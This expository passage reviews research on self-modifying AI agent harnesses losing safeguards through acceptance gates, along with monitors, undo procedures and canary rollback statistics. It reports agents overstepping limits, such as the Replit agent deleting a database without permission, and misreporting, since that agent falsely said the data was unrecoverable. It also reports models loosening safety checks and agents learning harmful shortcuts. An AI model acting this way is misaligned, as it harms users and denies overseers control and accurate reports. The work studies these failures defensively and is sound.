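The researchers used two simulated environments. In AppWorld, an agent does everyday tasks in apps such as Gmail and Venmo, and its notes contain login details. As a trap, the notes for some tasks also include another user's working login, which the agent never needs. The agent causes harm if it does anything in that user's account beyond logging in. In OpsSim, an agent clears old entries from a simulated computer service, and the trap is a note suggesting a command that would also delete entries still in use. A fixed program detects both kinds of harm, so the results don't depend on a language model's judgment.

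The starting harness in each environment contained four written safeguards. In AppWorld they were:

- an owner label, which names the user each note belongs to;
- a match rule, which lets the agent use a login from the notes only if it matches the requester's own;
- an account check, which tells the agent to confirm after logging in that the account is the requester's;
- a general warning to use only the requester's logins.

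The researchers measured harm for all 16 combinations of the four safeguards, and counted a harness as protected if it caused harm in at most 5% of trap tasks. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the agent's model, either the owner label or the match rule was enough on its own. The harm rate was 17% with only the general warning, 42% with only the account check, and 69% with no safeguards.

A deletion is masked if the harness is protected both before and after it. Such a deletion reduces the harness's margin, the smallest number of further deletions that would leave it unprotected. The full harness had a margin of 2, because deleting both the owner label and the match rule raised its harm rate to 5.8%, just over the limit.

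The table shows one harness during a run. The harness's gate accepted a candidate that scored higher on a set of 40 tasks, unless the candidate caused new harm on one of the trap tasks in that set.

| Change | Safeguards left | Harm rate | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All four | 0% | 2 |
| Account check deleted | Owner label, match rule, general warning | 0% | 2 |
| Owner label deleted | Match rule, general warning | 2.5% | 1 |
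| General warning deleted | Match rule | 0.8% | 1 |

The gate then rejected five proposals to delete the match rule. It had kept the harness protected, but only one safeguard was left.

Masked deletions add harm too rarely for a gate to detect it reliably. In the AppWorld tests, candidates with a masked deletion caused harm where the incumbent did not in 1.6% of trap tasks, compared with 42% for deletions that left the harness unprotected. A batch of 40 tasks contained about four traps, so the gate had roughly a 6% chance (1 − 0.984⁴) of detecting any new harm from a masked deletion. If the true rate were 0.8%, the gate would need about 200 trap tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a case.

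### Deletions accepted by chance

The researchers ran 411 such sequences of changes under ten gate rules. In 393 of them, a program proposed deleting one randomly chosen safeguard in each round, usually for eight rounds. These runs measure how a gate responds to deletions, not how often a real proposer would suggest them. In the other 18, a language model rewrote the harness freely.

In AppWorld, the safeguards had little effect on task success, so chance decided most comparisons. A greedy gate accepted 48% of proposed safeguard deletions. Five of its six harnesses ended unprotected, including four with no safeguards left. A paired significance test, which compares the two versions task by task, as PACE does, accepted 4% of deletions, and all six of its harnesses stayed protected.

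The paired test achieved this by accepting very few changes. It accepted a real improvement of 7.5 percentage points in only 8% of decisions, compared with 96% for the greedy gate. Its errors also accumulate over repeated rounds. In the researchers' simulation, the probability that a harness has lost its protection is 19% after 64 rounds and 77% after 200.

### Deletions that raise task success

If a safeguard slows the agent or stops it from finishing, deleting the safeguard produces a real gain in task success, so a significance test accepts the deletion.

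OpsSim agents had a limited number of steps, and the safeguards used some of them. With three steps, DeepSeek completed 30% of ordinary tasks under all four safeguards and 100% with none. At that limit, the paired test let 7 of 12 harnesses become unprotected, and the greedy gate let 11. With four steps, the safeguards did not measurably reduce task completion, and the paired test let 2 harnesses become unprotected, compared with 5 for the greedy gate.

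The researchers then controlled how often a single safeguard made an agent fail. The safeguard was a rule that the agent must ask an entry's owner before deleting the entry. On a fixed share of tasks the owner never replied, so an agent that followed the rule failed, while an agent without it succeeded. The size of the test batch also had an undesirable effect on the results.

As in Hu and Tang's study, a candidate needs at least five wins to pass the paired test, even if it loses no tasks. Five wins with no losses are a gain of 25 percentage points in a batch of 20 tasks, 12.5 in a batch of 40 and about 4 in a batch of 120. If the owner is silent on 15% of tasks, a batch of 20 contains at least five such tasks about 17% of the time, and a batch of 40 about 74% of the time. With a larger batch, the test can therefore detect smaller gains, including gains that come from dropping a safeguard.

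The runs showed the same pattern. With a 15-point penalty, all six harnesses tested on 20-task batches kept their protection, while all six tested on 40-task batches lost it. The researchers' simulation had predicted that about two of the six 20-task harnesses would lose protection, so chance probably exaggerated the difference.

When protection lowered the score by 3 points, five of six harnesses lost it with 120-task batches and none with 40-task batches. When it lowered the score by 8 points, five of six lost it with 120-task batches and one with 40-task batches. However, the 120 tasks came from a pool with only 60 ordinary ones, so they included many repeats, which the test counted as separate evidence. Counting each task once would have reversed four of the ten acceptances. The finding that protection is lost more often with larger batches is well supported, but the exact score reduction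 at which a 120-task gate fails is not.

A larger batch thus reduces false acceptances by the criterion "brings no gain" but can increase them by the criterion "removes protection".

Language models that were free to rewrite the harness rarely deleted a whole safeguard. When the researchers asked a model to make the harness cheaper to run, it loosened the checks. One rewrite had the agent check the account after login only if it was unsure who owned the note, so an agent that was confidently wrong would skip the check. With this check as the only safeguard, the harm rate was 38% under the original wording and 63% under the rewrite. The gates accepted ten edits to safety text in these runs, seven of which relaxed a check. On fresh tasks the ten edits raised success by an average of 7.5 points, so the gains the gates detected were mostly real.

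### The same harness under a weaker model

Losing safety margin does no harm as long as the remaining safeguards work. To test what happens when they fail, the researchers ran other models in the final AppWorld harnesses, unchanged. With the harness in the table, which kept only the match rule, Qwen3-30B misused logins in 57.5% of trap tasks. GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, both stronger models, did so in at most 5%.

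The pattern held across the harnesses that were still protected under DeepSeek. Under Qwen3-30B, harnesses approved by gates without a significance test misused logins in 30% of runs, compared with 0.4% for harnesses approved by the paired test. The difference was 16 percentage points under the smaller Qwen3-8B but only 2.5 points under the two GPT models.

DeepSeek could rely on either the owner label or the match rule, but Qwen3-30B relied mainly on the label. It misused logins in 2 of 200 runs when the harness had the label and at least one other safeguard, in 9 of 40 when it had only the label, and in 89 of 200 when the label was missing. A safeguard can therefore look redundant with one model and still be the main protection with another.

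The size of the effect is weaker evidence about ordinary model changes, because both Qwen models solved only about 5% of ordinary AppWorld tasks and few operators would choose them as replacements for this work.

### GEPA's edits outside the safety rules

The researchers also ran an unmodified version of GEPA, the instruction-search program that Hu and Tang tested. GEPA used a greedy gate that kept a rewrite if it beat the previous version on four tasks, and the score included only task success. One of the three runs returned the starting harness. The other two produced harnesses that scored 11 and 22 points higher on validation tasks, but on fresh tasks one solved 35% and the other 45%, compared with 40% for the original.

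All three final harnesses kept the login rules word for word and caused no harm with DeepSeek. But the two changed harnesses had a new template for the notes, with an instruction to log in using the stored details. With Qwen3-30B, they misused logins in 2 of 40 and 5 of 40 runs, while the original harness did so in none of 80. DeepSeek followed the rules over the template, but the weaker Qwen3-30B did not always do so. Seven harmful runs across a handful of tasks show that this can happen, but they are too few to estimate how often.

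A reviewer that looked for weakened safeguards would not have helped. A language-model judge flagged 17 of GEPA's 45 rewrites of the login rules as weakening a check. The researchers read those 17 and found that only two weakened a check, while 13 replaced a rule with a stricter one. The same judge marked every safeguard in both harmful harnesses as intact.

### The predictions that failed

Before each round of experiments, the researchers recorded their predictions and the code for scoring them. Of 177 predictions, 113 held, 49 failed, 9 held in part and 6 could not be scored. The main claims rested on 14 tests, and only seven came out as predicted. Three others showed an effect in the predicted direction, but it was too small to meet the prediction, and two showed a larger effect than predicted. In the remaining two, gates that checked for harm protected the harness less well than expected.

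One of those two concerned a version of OpsSim with exactly one safeguard against each kind of trap. The researchers had predicted that a gate that checked the trap tasks in its batch would protect all six harnesses, because no other safeguard could hide the effect of deleting one. Five of the six became unprotected, because each deletion caused harm only on its own kind of trap, and a batch with about four trap tasks often contained none of that kind.

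The researchers also came to the explanation of chance deletions late. They first predicted that deleting safeguards would bring real gains in AppWorld, and changed their account when that result did not replicate. Their predictions about batch size all held. Overall, the record supports the direction of the main results better than their exact size.

### Three remedies and their costs

The researchers compared three ways to preserve safeguards. A harm audit runs every promising candidate 120 times on trap tasks and rejects it if it causes any new harm or exceeds the 5% limit. Freezing resets chosen safety text to its original wording before each test. A removal test removes each of the candidate's safeguards in turn, runs 30 trap tasks on each reduced version, and accepts the candidate only if every reduced version is still protected. Software engineers use a similar method, called mutation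 testing, to see whether their tests would detect a missing check.

The table shows results for six harnesses per gate. In OpsSim, agents had three steps, and the original harness completed 27% of ordinary tasks.

| Gate | Extra harm tests | Unprotected in AppWorld | Misuse under Qwen3-30B | Unprotected in OpsSim | OpsSim tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | None | 5 of 6 | 48% | 5 of 6 | 100% |
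| Paired test | None | 0 of 6 | 0.4% | 4 of 6 | 100% |
| Greedy, with a check of traps in the batch | None | 1 of 6 | 40% | 4 of 6 | 99% |
| Greedy, with a harm audit | 120 per candidate | 0 of 6 | 21% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Greedy, with removal tests | 30 per safeguard | 0 of 6 | 4% | 0 of 6 | 65% |
| Greedy, with the ask-the-owner rule frozen | None | Not tested | Not tested | 0 of 6 | 95% |

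The harm audit kept every AppWorld harness protected, but five of the six could not have lost another safeguard. Removal tests took a similar number of runs, about 1,200 over the six harnesses, and left more safeguards in place. They kept three of the four OpsSim safeguards, which is why those agents completed only 65% of tasks, still more than twice as many as with the original harness. With only 30 trap tasks per safeguard, the test also wrongly passes a version with a true harm rate of 10% about 18% of the time.

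Freezing was the easiest remedy. In OpsSim, it protected the one rule that was sufficient on its own and let the agent drop the others. In four AppWorld runs, the researchers froze all the safety text while a language model rewrote the rest of each harness. The resulting harnesses solved 72.5% of ordinary tasks on average, up from 40%, and misused logins in 1.9% of runs under Qwen3-30B.

But freezing works only if the designers know which text matters, and it doesn't restrict the rest of the text. One harness acquired a tip outside the frozen section against using steps on extra account checks. Removal tests have a similar weakness, because they check whether a safeguard is necessary, not how it is worded. In all three runs where a language model wrote freely under this gate, it weakened the match rule.

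The two methods could be combined. Removal tests can find the safeguards that provide the protection, and freezing can then preserve them without further overhead.

### Updates that are unsafe only together

Acceptable changes can add up to an unsafe system when they delete safeguards, and also when changes to different parts of the harness interact. Suppose one update adds Bob to the list of people who may see account details, and another saves a bank account in the agent's memory. Neither update exposes the account by itself, because Bob needs both the permission and a saved account to see its details.

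Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used this example in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* and looked for real cases. They took updates to memory, prompts, skills and tools from established self-improvement methods, and ran each request four times: with neither of two updates, with each one alone, and with both. A pair of updates was eligible only if the original harness was safe and each update alone was safe and useful. Nobody designed the updates or the requests as attacks.

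| Benchmark | Eligible pairs | Unsafe together | Still unsafe with a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 157 | 22 (14.0%) | 2 (1.3%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 11 | 2 (18.2%) | 0 |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,243 | 19 (1.5%) | 1 (0.08%) |

The AgentDojo rate rests on narrow evidence. All the requests were versions of one banking task, calculating a refund, and the pairs came from only 11 updates. Every pair included the same new tool, so the 22 failures are not independent, and another tool might have produced none. The Agent Security Bench pairs came from 47 tasks in ten fields, including law and medicine, and probably better indicate how common such failures are among varied updates. Zhang and colleagues don't claim to estimate how often these failures occur in deployed systems.

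Testing every pair of updates would still miss some unsafe combinations. In 15 of 138 eligible triples on AgentDojo and 3 of 578 on Agent Security Bench, the three updates were unsafe together even though each update and each pair was safe. The number of combinations also grows quickly. A harness with 20 memory entries, 20 prompts or skills and 20 tools has 9,200 possible pairs and triples of items from different types, and one more tool adds 440.

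Zhang and colleagues therefore move part of the checking from the gate to the running system. Their monitor keeps a map of harness parts that might interact dangerously. When an update arrives, the monitor searches only the part of the map near the change for new combinations, and a small language model discards the implausible ones. If all the parts of a combination on the map become active in the same decision, the monitor checks the agent's next action before it takes effect.

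The monitor checked 20 to 34% of actions and added 20 to 33 seconds per task, compared with 81 to 140 seconds for checking every action. Re-testing the whole harness after each update left six unsafe AgentDojo pairs, three times as many as the monitor left. The residual rates in the table are probably optimistic because the monitor judged each action by the same safety criterion that the benchmark used to score it. An operator would have to write such a criterion, and the monitor would miss harms that the criterion omitted.

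### Safety over many rounds of learning

Other studies let agents learn from experience and measure how their safety changes. In most cases, the agents kept a change because it helped with a task, so the results show what can pass a gate that checks only task success.

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) coined the term "misevolution" for self-modification that goes wrong without anyone intending it. In one experiment, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B summarised strategies from its own attempts at ordinary software repairs. Before this, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. After three rounds, with the strategies in its input and the model's weights unchanged, it refused 54.4%, and the share of requests on which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

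Training the weights had a similar effect. Shao and colleagues trained two models with 7 billion weights on coding problems the models set themselves, and measured safety every ten steps for 200 steps. Safety declined gradually throughout, and a gate could not have identified any single step as the cause. After self-training, another agent that operated a computer carried out harmful instructions it had previously refused.

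An agent can also learn a bad shortcut from its memory. Shao and colleagues describe a customer-service agent that learned to associate refunds with good ratings and began to offer unrequested refunds. In tests with 40 work histories, leading models of 2025 chose the action that had scored well in the past instead of acting in the user's or company's interests in more than 60% of cases. The researchers invented these histories for the tests, so the figure measures how easily a misleading record sways a model, not how often real records mislead.

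Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, studied how harm passes through skills, the written procedures an agent saves for later tasks. For example, a user asks a coding agent to set up a script that sends a project's private settings to an outside address, and to save this as the standard method. Much later, another user asks for the standard scripts, and the agent installs the one that leaks the settings.

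Mao and colleagues tested 21 combinations of agents and learning methods, all with the same underlying model. Each agent worked through 18 tasks, half of them malicious, and then received three harmless tasks in a new session, where only its saved skills carried over. All 21 combinations wrote unsafe skills, 19 retrieved them in the new session, and 15 caused harm there. On average, 13.1% of the harmless tasks ended in harm. When they replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones, the average was 1.5%.

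This result and the finding that a coding agent became less safe through ordinary repairs can both be true, because the two studies measured different behaviors. Shao and colleagues measured whether an agent still refused harmful requests, while Mao and colleagues measured whether it caused harm when the request was harmless. An agent can get worse at refusing harmful requests without causing harm when given harmless ones.

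Mao and colleagues also tested a gate called SafeEvolve on one of the agents. A language model examines each new skill and deletes or narrows the unsafe parts, and the system later retires skills that have led to harm. SafeEvolve reduced harm in the new session from 21.3% to 4.0%, but the share of tasks completed fell from 53.3% to 40.7%. A version that first checked whether a repaired skill still worked completed 52.0% of tasks, with harm at 5.3%. A control version that managed skills the same way but had no information about safety reduced harm to 8.0% and completed 72.0% of tasks. Much of the benefit therefore came from managing skills more carefully in general.

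*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) studied personal assistants with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, finances and health records. The assistants changed their instructions, memory or tools during ordinary tasks, then faced new tasks in which those changes could do harm. For instance, one assistant wrote a tool that hid sensitive details only if the assistant remembered to request this.

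The modified assistants failed 316 of 720 safety tests (44%), and unmodified copies failed none. This contrast is largely due to the method, because an automated search had rewritten the tasks to find cases in which the modified assistant failed and the copy did not. Across all the versions that the search tried, the modified assistants failed 1,105 of 3,435 tests (32%) and the copies failed 833 (24%). The eight-point difference is a better estimate of how much self-modification raised the failure rate, although the search was still steering towards failures. In the selected cases, the modified assistants also completed more tasks (47% compared with 36%), so a gate that measured only task completion would have favoured them.

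Das and colleagues detected much of this harm by monitoring the written reasoning of one model, Kimi K2.5. The monitor caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the failures caused by changed instructions or memory, but only 55% of those caused by changed tools or skills, because an agent can call a faulty tool without the fault appearing in its reasoning.

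### From laboratory rates to deployed systems

The harm in a deployed system depends on how often the proposer suggests a dangerous change, how often the gate accepts it, and how often later use exposes the damage. In these experiments, the researchers set the first rate themselves by planting deletions, supplying malicious tasks or searching for failures, and mostly measured the other two. This is a sensible way to study a rare event, but it leaves the event's natural frequency unknown.

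How often proposals weaken safeguards varies with small design choices. In *Masked Erosion*, a language-model judge found weakened safeguards in none of 40 proposals when the proposer could only add tips, in 8 of 50 when it rewrote the harness in full, and in 12 of 50 when it had instructions to reduce costs. The judge was not fully reliable, but the same model would clearly pose very different risks to an operator under different instructions.

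The harm rates also depend on the model's default behavior. The researchers removed or omitted safeguards in three further simulations, and strong models mostly behaved safely anyway. In a simulated shop, DeepSeek lost the rule requiring it to ask before changing customers' records, but it still asked before all 136 changes it made. In such cases, losing the written rule has no visible effect until someone switches to a model that behaves differently by default.

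Deployed systems could do better than the systems in these experiments, because operators can add human approval, canaries and limits on what an agent may access. They could also do worse, because most of the experiments lasted no more than a few dozen tasks or rounds, and a system used for a year has far more time to lose safeguards and accumulate combinations of changes. An operator could start measuring its own risk by recording how many candidate changes alter safety text and running removal tests on those the gate accepts.

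## Experiments on undoing a change

If a gate accepts a harmful change, the operator can still try to undo it. Undoing a change to a prompt may only require restoring the old text. Most other changes have effects on the running system or the outside world that remain after the old code is restored.

### What old code does not restore

In an example from *EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026), an agent raises a timeout, the time a system waits for an answer, from 30 seconds to 60. Nobody can work out the old value from the new settings, so the system has to save it before making the change. It must also record whether the setting existed before, because if it didn't, undoing the change means deleting the setting.

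Undoing some changes takes more than restoring a saved value. Many harnesses pass each request through an ordered chain of processing steps, called middleware, and undoing an insertion requires a record of the previous order. A change may also open a network connection or register a listener, a function that runs when a certain event occurs. Restoring the old code can leave the connection open and the listener active. The connection's identifier doesn't exist until the change runs, so the change itself has to produce a receipt that records it.

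Changes to memory and skills can spread further. Wei and colleagues point out that in a company, other teams may already have adopted a faulty procedure. Someone then has to find every team that uses it, withdraw the affected version and repair the workflows that depend on it.

Later changes can also depend on an earlier one. A robot's previous grasping program may no longer work with a revised memory format, so *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) recommends restoring a set of compatible versions instead of a single old file. A partial reversal can make a failure worse, as it did at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012.

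### How EvoUndo tests an undo procedure

In EvoUndo, a language model writes each change together with a procedure for undoing it. Let s be the state before the change m, w(s) the record saved beforehand and r(s) the receipt. The undo procedure u should give

u(m(s), w(s), r(s)) = s,

apart from details that don't matter, such as timestamps. The test repeats this round trip from many starting states. A procedure that always wrote 30 into the timeout would pass in the state the model had seen and fail wherever the old value was different. Some starting states lack a setting, for example, and others already contain a tool with the same name.

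The model also declares which parts of the system its change affects, and EvoUndo checks this declaration by comparing the system's state before and after the change. In a separate experiment, the check flagged all 300 declarations from which the researchers had removed an effect and none of the 300 complete ones.

In their main experiment, Sah and colleagues gave the model gpt-oss-120b one attempt at each of 600 tasks in a simulated harness. The change improved the system's capability in 478 tasks, but the undo procedure failed the test in 197 of those (41%). A gate that checked only for improvement would have accepted all 478 changes.

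| What the task changed | Changes that improved capability | Undo procedures that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Settings | 96 | 0 |
| Tools | 85 | 47 |
| Middleware | 76 | 75 |
| Listeners | 100 | 9 |
| Files and other resources | 61 | 35 |
| Several parts at once | 60 | 31 |

### Missing instructions and missing details

Sah and colleagues then kept each of the 197 changes fixed and asked the model to rewrite only the undo procedure, up to four times, with feedback from the test. None of the four kinds of feedback they tried led to a working procedure. Yet each kind had been enough to repair 101 to 117 of 120 procedures that the researchers had broken on purpose.

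For each of the 120 broken procedures, there was a working version that the model could have expressed. EvoUndo restricts undo procedures to a fixed set of instructions. The original set could restore settings, prompts, tools and request routing, but not middleware order, listeners, files or connections. To find out how many of the 197 changes were reversible, the researchers wrote an oracle, a fixed program that saves the old state of everything a change touches and restores it in reverse order. The oracle could undo 48 of the changes with the original instructions and 191 with an extended set. Its simple rules could not undo the other six, but those changes may still be reversible.

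In 143 failed cases, the original language lacked the necessary instructions, which Sah and colleagues call a problem of expressivity. In the 48 failed cases where its instructions were sufficient, they suspected a problem of grounding, meaning that the model didn't know exactly which parts of the state were still wrong. They tested both explanations by combining two languages with two levels of feedback. General feedback named the affected subsystem and the type of error, while detailed feedback also listed the exact locations and remaining differences.

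| Feedback | Instructions | Undone, of the 48 | Undone, of the 143 | Undone, of all 197 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | Original | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Detailed | Original | 38 | 0 | 38 |
| General | Extended | 38 | 142 | 180 |
| Detailed | Extended | 34 | 133 | 167 |

The evidence for expressivity is very strong, since feedback can't help a model use an instruction that doesn't exist. The evidence for grounding is less clear. Detailed feedback helped with the original instructions, but the extended set also recovered 38 of the 48 without detailed feedback.

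Both effects appeared again when the researchers tested Qwen3.8-27B on 96 of the tasks. But with general feedback and the extended instructions, Qwen undid only 18 of the 48 changes that needed them, compared with 47 for gpt-oss-120b. So whether a system can undo a change in practice also depends on which model writes the procedure.

Most of the failures came from a limitation of the original language. With the extended language, 461 of the 478 useful changes (96%) had an undo procedure that passed, so the 41% is not an estimate of how many self-modifications are irreversible.

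### The rule of 19 out of 20

To pass, an undo procedure had to work in all ten starting states used for feedback. It also had to work in at least 19 of 20 hidden states of a similar kind, and in at least 19 of 20 hidden states with an unfamiliar structure. The number 19 comes from a requirement that the lower end of a 95% confidence interval for the success rate be at least 85%. Sah and colleagues calculated it with a common approximation,

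p − 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the observed success rate and n the number of states. For 19 successes in 20, this gives 85.4%.

The approximation is poor for small samples with success rates near 100%. For 20 successes in 20, it gives a lower bound of 100%, even though 20 successes can't rule out failures. The exact 95% interval starts at about 75% for 19 successes in 20 and at 83% for 20 in 20, so no result on 20 states could have met the requirement under the exact method.

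Sah and colleagues checked whether using the Wilson interval, which is more accurate for small samples, would have changed their results. They pooled the 40 hidden states and applied the same 85% threshold, and every decision stayed the same. A procedure with 38 successes out of 40 would fail this pooled test, so every accepted procedure must have succeeded in at least 39. The exact interval for 39 out of 40 starts at about 87%.

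This defends the published results well, but not the rule. It also applies only to the two groups of states combined. If a procedure has one failure among the unfamiliar states, the lower end of the interval for that group is still 75%. Between attempts, the model also received summaries of its results on the hidden states, which may have helped it fit those particular 40.

A later experiment removed that feedback and used 300 new tasks with 100 hidden states. When a procedure had to work in only two visible states, 30 of the 179 that passed (17%) failed the hidden test. When it had to work in 20, all 105 that passed also met the hidden requirement. But the stricter rule rejected 47 procedures that would have met it too. A procedure that works in 96% of states has a 56% chance of failing at least once in 20.

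### Undoing one change and keeping later ones

An operator may discover a bad change only after the system has made several good ones. Sah and colleagues therefore made a second, legitimate change in each of the 300 new tasks and then tried to undo only the first.

| Method | Second change in a different part | Second change in the same part |
|---|---|---|
| Restore a copy of the whole state | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
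| Restore only what the first change touched | 300 of 300 | 159 of 300 |
| Run the undo procedure written by the model | 243 of 300 | 131 of 300 |

Restoring a full copy always failed because it erased the second change. Saving only the affected values worked best, and the undo procedure written by the model never succeeded where that method failed. Sah and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that model-written procedures may be useful where direct restoration isn't possible, but they have not shown an advantage there. An operator who can copy the affected values should therefore do that rather than rely on a model-written procedure.

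Neither method was reliable when both changes affected the same part. For example, if one change inserts a rate limiter into the middleware chain and the next adds a logging step, restoring the old chain removes both.

### Rules that stay on trial

A system can also avoid some of these problems by treating each change as temporary until evidence supports it. In the self-healing harness by Tayebati and colleagues, a rule that the agent writes for itself can take effect immediately, but it stays in force after the trial only if it passes the gate. Otherwise, the harness removes the rule's text from use.

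The preferred evidence comes from the replay test described earlier. If replay is impossible, the harness monitors the next three sessions and keeps the rule if the failure that prompted it disappears or its rate falls by at least five percentage points. Unlike replay, this trial doesn't check whether the rule has broken anything else.

The trial is also easy to pass. If there is no record of how often the failure used to occur, the harness uses a default rate of 100%. A useless rule then passes unless the failure appears in all three trial sessions. If the true rate is 50%, it passes 87.5% of the time.

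Across 16 runs with four models, the agents proposed 2,306 rules and the harness kept 1,244 (54%). On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks where replay would have required rebuilding the whole environment, the harness kept all 70 proposed rules. In the airline customer-service runs, a mistake in the units of the replay budget ended many replays before the relevant behaviour occurred. Kept rules therefore had much weaker support in some runs than in others.

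Agents with the harness completed more of their tasks on average than unmodified agents in all 16 comparisons, but the difference was statistically clear in only two. In the largest of these, the average score rose from 0.701 to 0.723. Overall costs rose by 72%, and tasks took roughly 1.7 to 7 times as long. Tayebati and colleagues did not test a version that kept every rule without a trial, so the results don't show how much the gate contributed.

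In the run where performance declined as rules accumulated, a further check should have detected the decline. It replays stored cases under all active rules together and flags a drop of at least 0.05 on any case. But the stored cases came only from sessions with a detected failure, while the decline consisted of small losses spread over many tasks. Replay may also fail to recreate the conditions in which the agent searches a large collection of rules.

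Even if an operator had found and retired a harmful early rule, the remaining collection would have differed from one that developed without it, because each rule the harness keeps affects which failures occur next, and so which rules the agent writes in response.

Retiring a rule also doesn't undo what the agent did while the rule was on trial. Tayebati and colleagues state that their guarantees don't exclude failures from irreversible actions.

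### Effects outside the system

The deletion tool from the earlier example would probably pass EvoUndo's test. Installing it replaces one tool with another, which a saved copy of the old tool can reverse. The state that EvoUndo compares doesn't include the customers' databases. Sah and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't model outside services and that irreversible effects require compensation.

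Luo and colleagues write that rollback in robots "restores only computational state", so it can't repair a damaged gripper or a crushed object. Wei and colleagues add that it can't undo injuries or missed opportunities for medical treatment. Harm can also occur before the gate accepts or rejects a change, while the robot is exploring or testing a candidate. Luo and colleagues therefore want limits on trials, and a way to stop them, to be in place before the system accepts any change.

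In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the entrepreneur community SaaStr, reported that a Replit coding agent had deleted a database without permission. The agent told him the database could not be restored. According to a Replit spokesperson cited in IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, that claim was a hallucination, and saved checkpoints made the deletion reversible. Replit has since had the agent consult the company's documentation before answering such questions.

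The agent caused this harm without modifying itself, but a tool that an agent writes for itself could do the same damage. The case also shows that an agent's account of what can be recovered can be wrong, so operators should find out for themselves by practising a restore before they need one.

Restoring a saved copy also can't undo every effect of an agent's actions. An executive at Rubrik, which sells rollback software for agents, told IT Brew that bank transfers and actions outside a company's own systems are harder to undo. If the Replit agent had sent the database to a stranger, restoring it would not have made the data private again.

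### Changes that need limits before acceptance

How much protection a change needs before acceptance depends on what it could affect in the worst case, which may be much more than what it edits.

| What the change could affect | Preparation before acceptance | What rollback may leave behind |
|---|---|---|
| Settings, prompts and tools | Save the old values and test the undo procedure | Little, if no later change depends on them |
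| Memory, skills and shared structures | Record what derives from them and keep compatible versions | Lost or broken later changes |
| The operator's own databases | Make a backup, practise restoring it and limit deletions | Gaps since the last backup, and decisions based on wrong data |
| Payments, messages and private data | Require approval or limit amounts and recipients | The payment, message or disclosure |
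| Physical objects and people | Limit force and speed, and install an emergency stop | Damage, wear and injury |

For the cases in the first two rows, a tested undo procedure may be enough protection. The cases in the last two rows, and databases without a reliable backup, need limits that prevent or contain the harm. Wei and colleagues recommend keeping emergency stops, force and speed limits, and authorization checks outside the part of the system that the agent can edit. The limits must apply from the first trial, because a candidate can act while it is being tested.

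A limit on the rate of an action also gives a simple bound on the damage:

largest loss = permitted rate × time until someone stops the change.

In the earlier example, a day passed before a customer complained about the deletion tool. With a limit of 100 deletions an hour, the tool could have removed at most 2,400 records in that time. Better live metrics might shorten the delay, but the hourly limit still applies if they don't detect the problem. Rate limits don't help when a single action, such as publishing a password, can cause the harm, so those actions need approval each time.

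Changes that weaken recovery belong in the same restricted group, even though they cause no immediate harm. For example, an agent trying to reduce storage costs might propose keeping checkpoints for one day instead of thirty. The change would pass every task test. The operator could easily restore the old setting later, but not the checkpoints the system had already deleted.

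## Rollback triggers in large software services

An operator can undo a harmful change only after noticing the harm. Large software services use rollback triggers to detect harm automatically, because testing before release misses many faults. *RippleGUItester* (2026) reports, for example, that 12.2% of the 97,347 changes merged into Firefox between May 2019 and January 2025 introduced new bugs despite tests and code review.

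### How a metric trigger works

Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter for engineers who run online services, describes a procedure that starts with choosing metrics, such as the share of requests that end in an error. Good metrics reflect problems users would notice and don't change for unrelated reasons. Google recommends using no more than about a dozen.

The operator sends a small share of traffic to the new version, called the canary, and compares it with a control group that runs the old version over the same period. Comparing the service before and after the release is riskier because usage changes over time. After a Monday release, for instance, the operator would be comparing a working day with a weekend.

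The monitoring system also has to report the two groups separately. In Google's example, the new version fails 20% of its requests but receives only 5% of the traffic. The error rate for the whole service is then 1%, which could be mistaken for ordinary noise.

Tightening the rollback threshold catches more bad releases but also stops more harmless ones. The canary must run long enough to handle a typical mix of requests, preferably including a busy period, because many performance faults appear only under heavy load. If a canary lasts 30 minutes but the metric counts errors over the past hour, errors from before the release can make the canary fail.

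Finally, the release system acts on the result by continuing, stopping the release, restoring the old version or calling an engineer. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes Google's shared service for making these comparisons. The service evaluated hundreds of thousands of changes a day, needed at least five minutes of data for each, and failed a change if any check failed.

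### How long a rare harm takes to detect

Five minutes of data can reveal a crash that affects many users, but rare harms take far longer. Suppose the old version causes harm in a share p of requests and the new version in a share q. For small rates, the number of requests needed in each group is roughly

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (p + q) / (q − p)².

The value 1.645 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real increase. If the harm rate rises from 1 to 2 in 10,000, the formula gives about 185,000 requests per group. A canary that receives 10,000 requests a day would need about 18.5 days to collect that many.

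| Harm rate, old version | Harm rate, new version | Requests in each group | Time at 10,000 requests a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2 in 100 | 1,850 | 4.5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 in 1,000 | 18,500 | 1.9 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 | 185,000 | 18.5 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2 in 100,000 | 1.85 million | 6 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.05 in 10,000 | 51 million | 14 years |

After one day, the operator in the third row would expect two harmful events in the canary and one in the control group. An exact test would detect the difference only about 2% of the time. A larger control group would help, but the canary would still need about nine days even if the operator knew the old rate exactly.

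Over the full 18.5 days, about 37 harmful events occur in the canary group, half of them due to the change. Making both groups ten times larger would shorten the wait to less than two days but would not reduce the number of harmful events, because the test depends on the event count, not the elapsed time. An operator who cannot accept even a few such events needs a safeguard that prevents them.

The formula also assumes that the operator runs the test once, at the end. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) reports that developers at Netflix often checked such tests early. The company therefore invested in sequential tests, which, like PACE's betting game, allow repeated checks.

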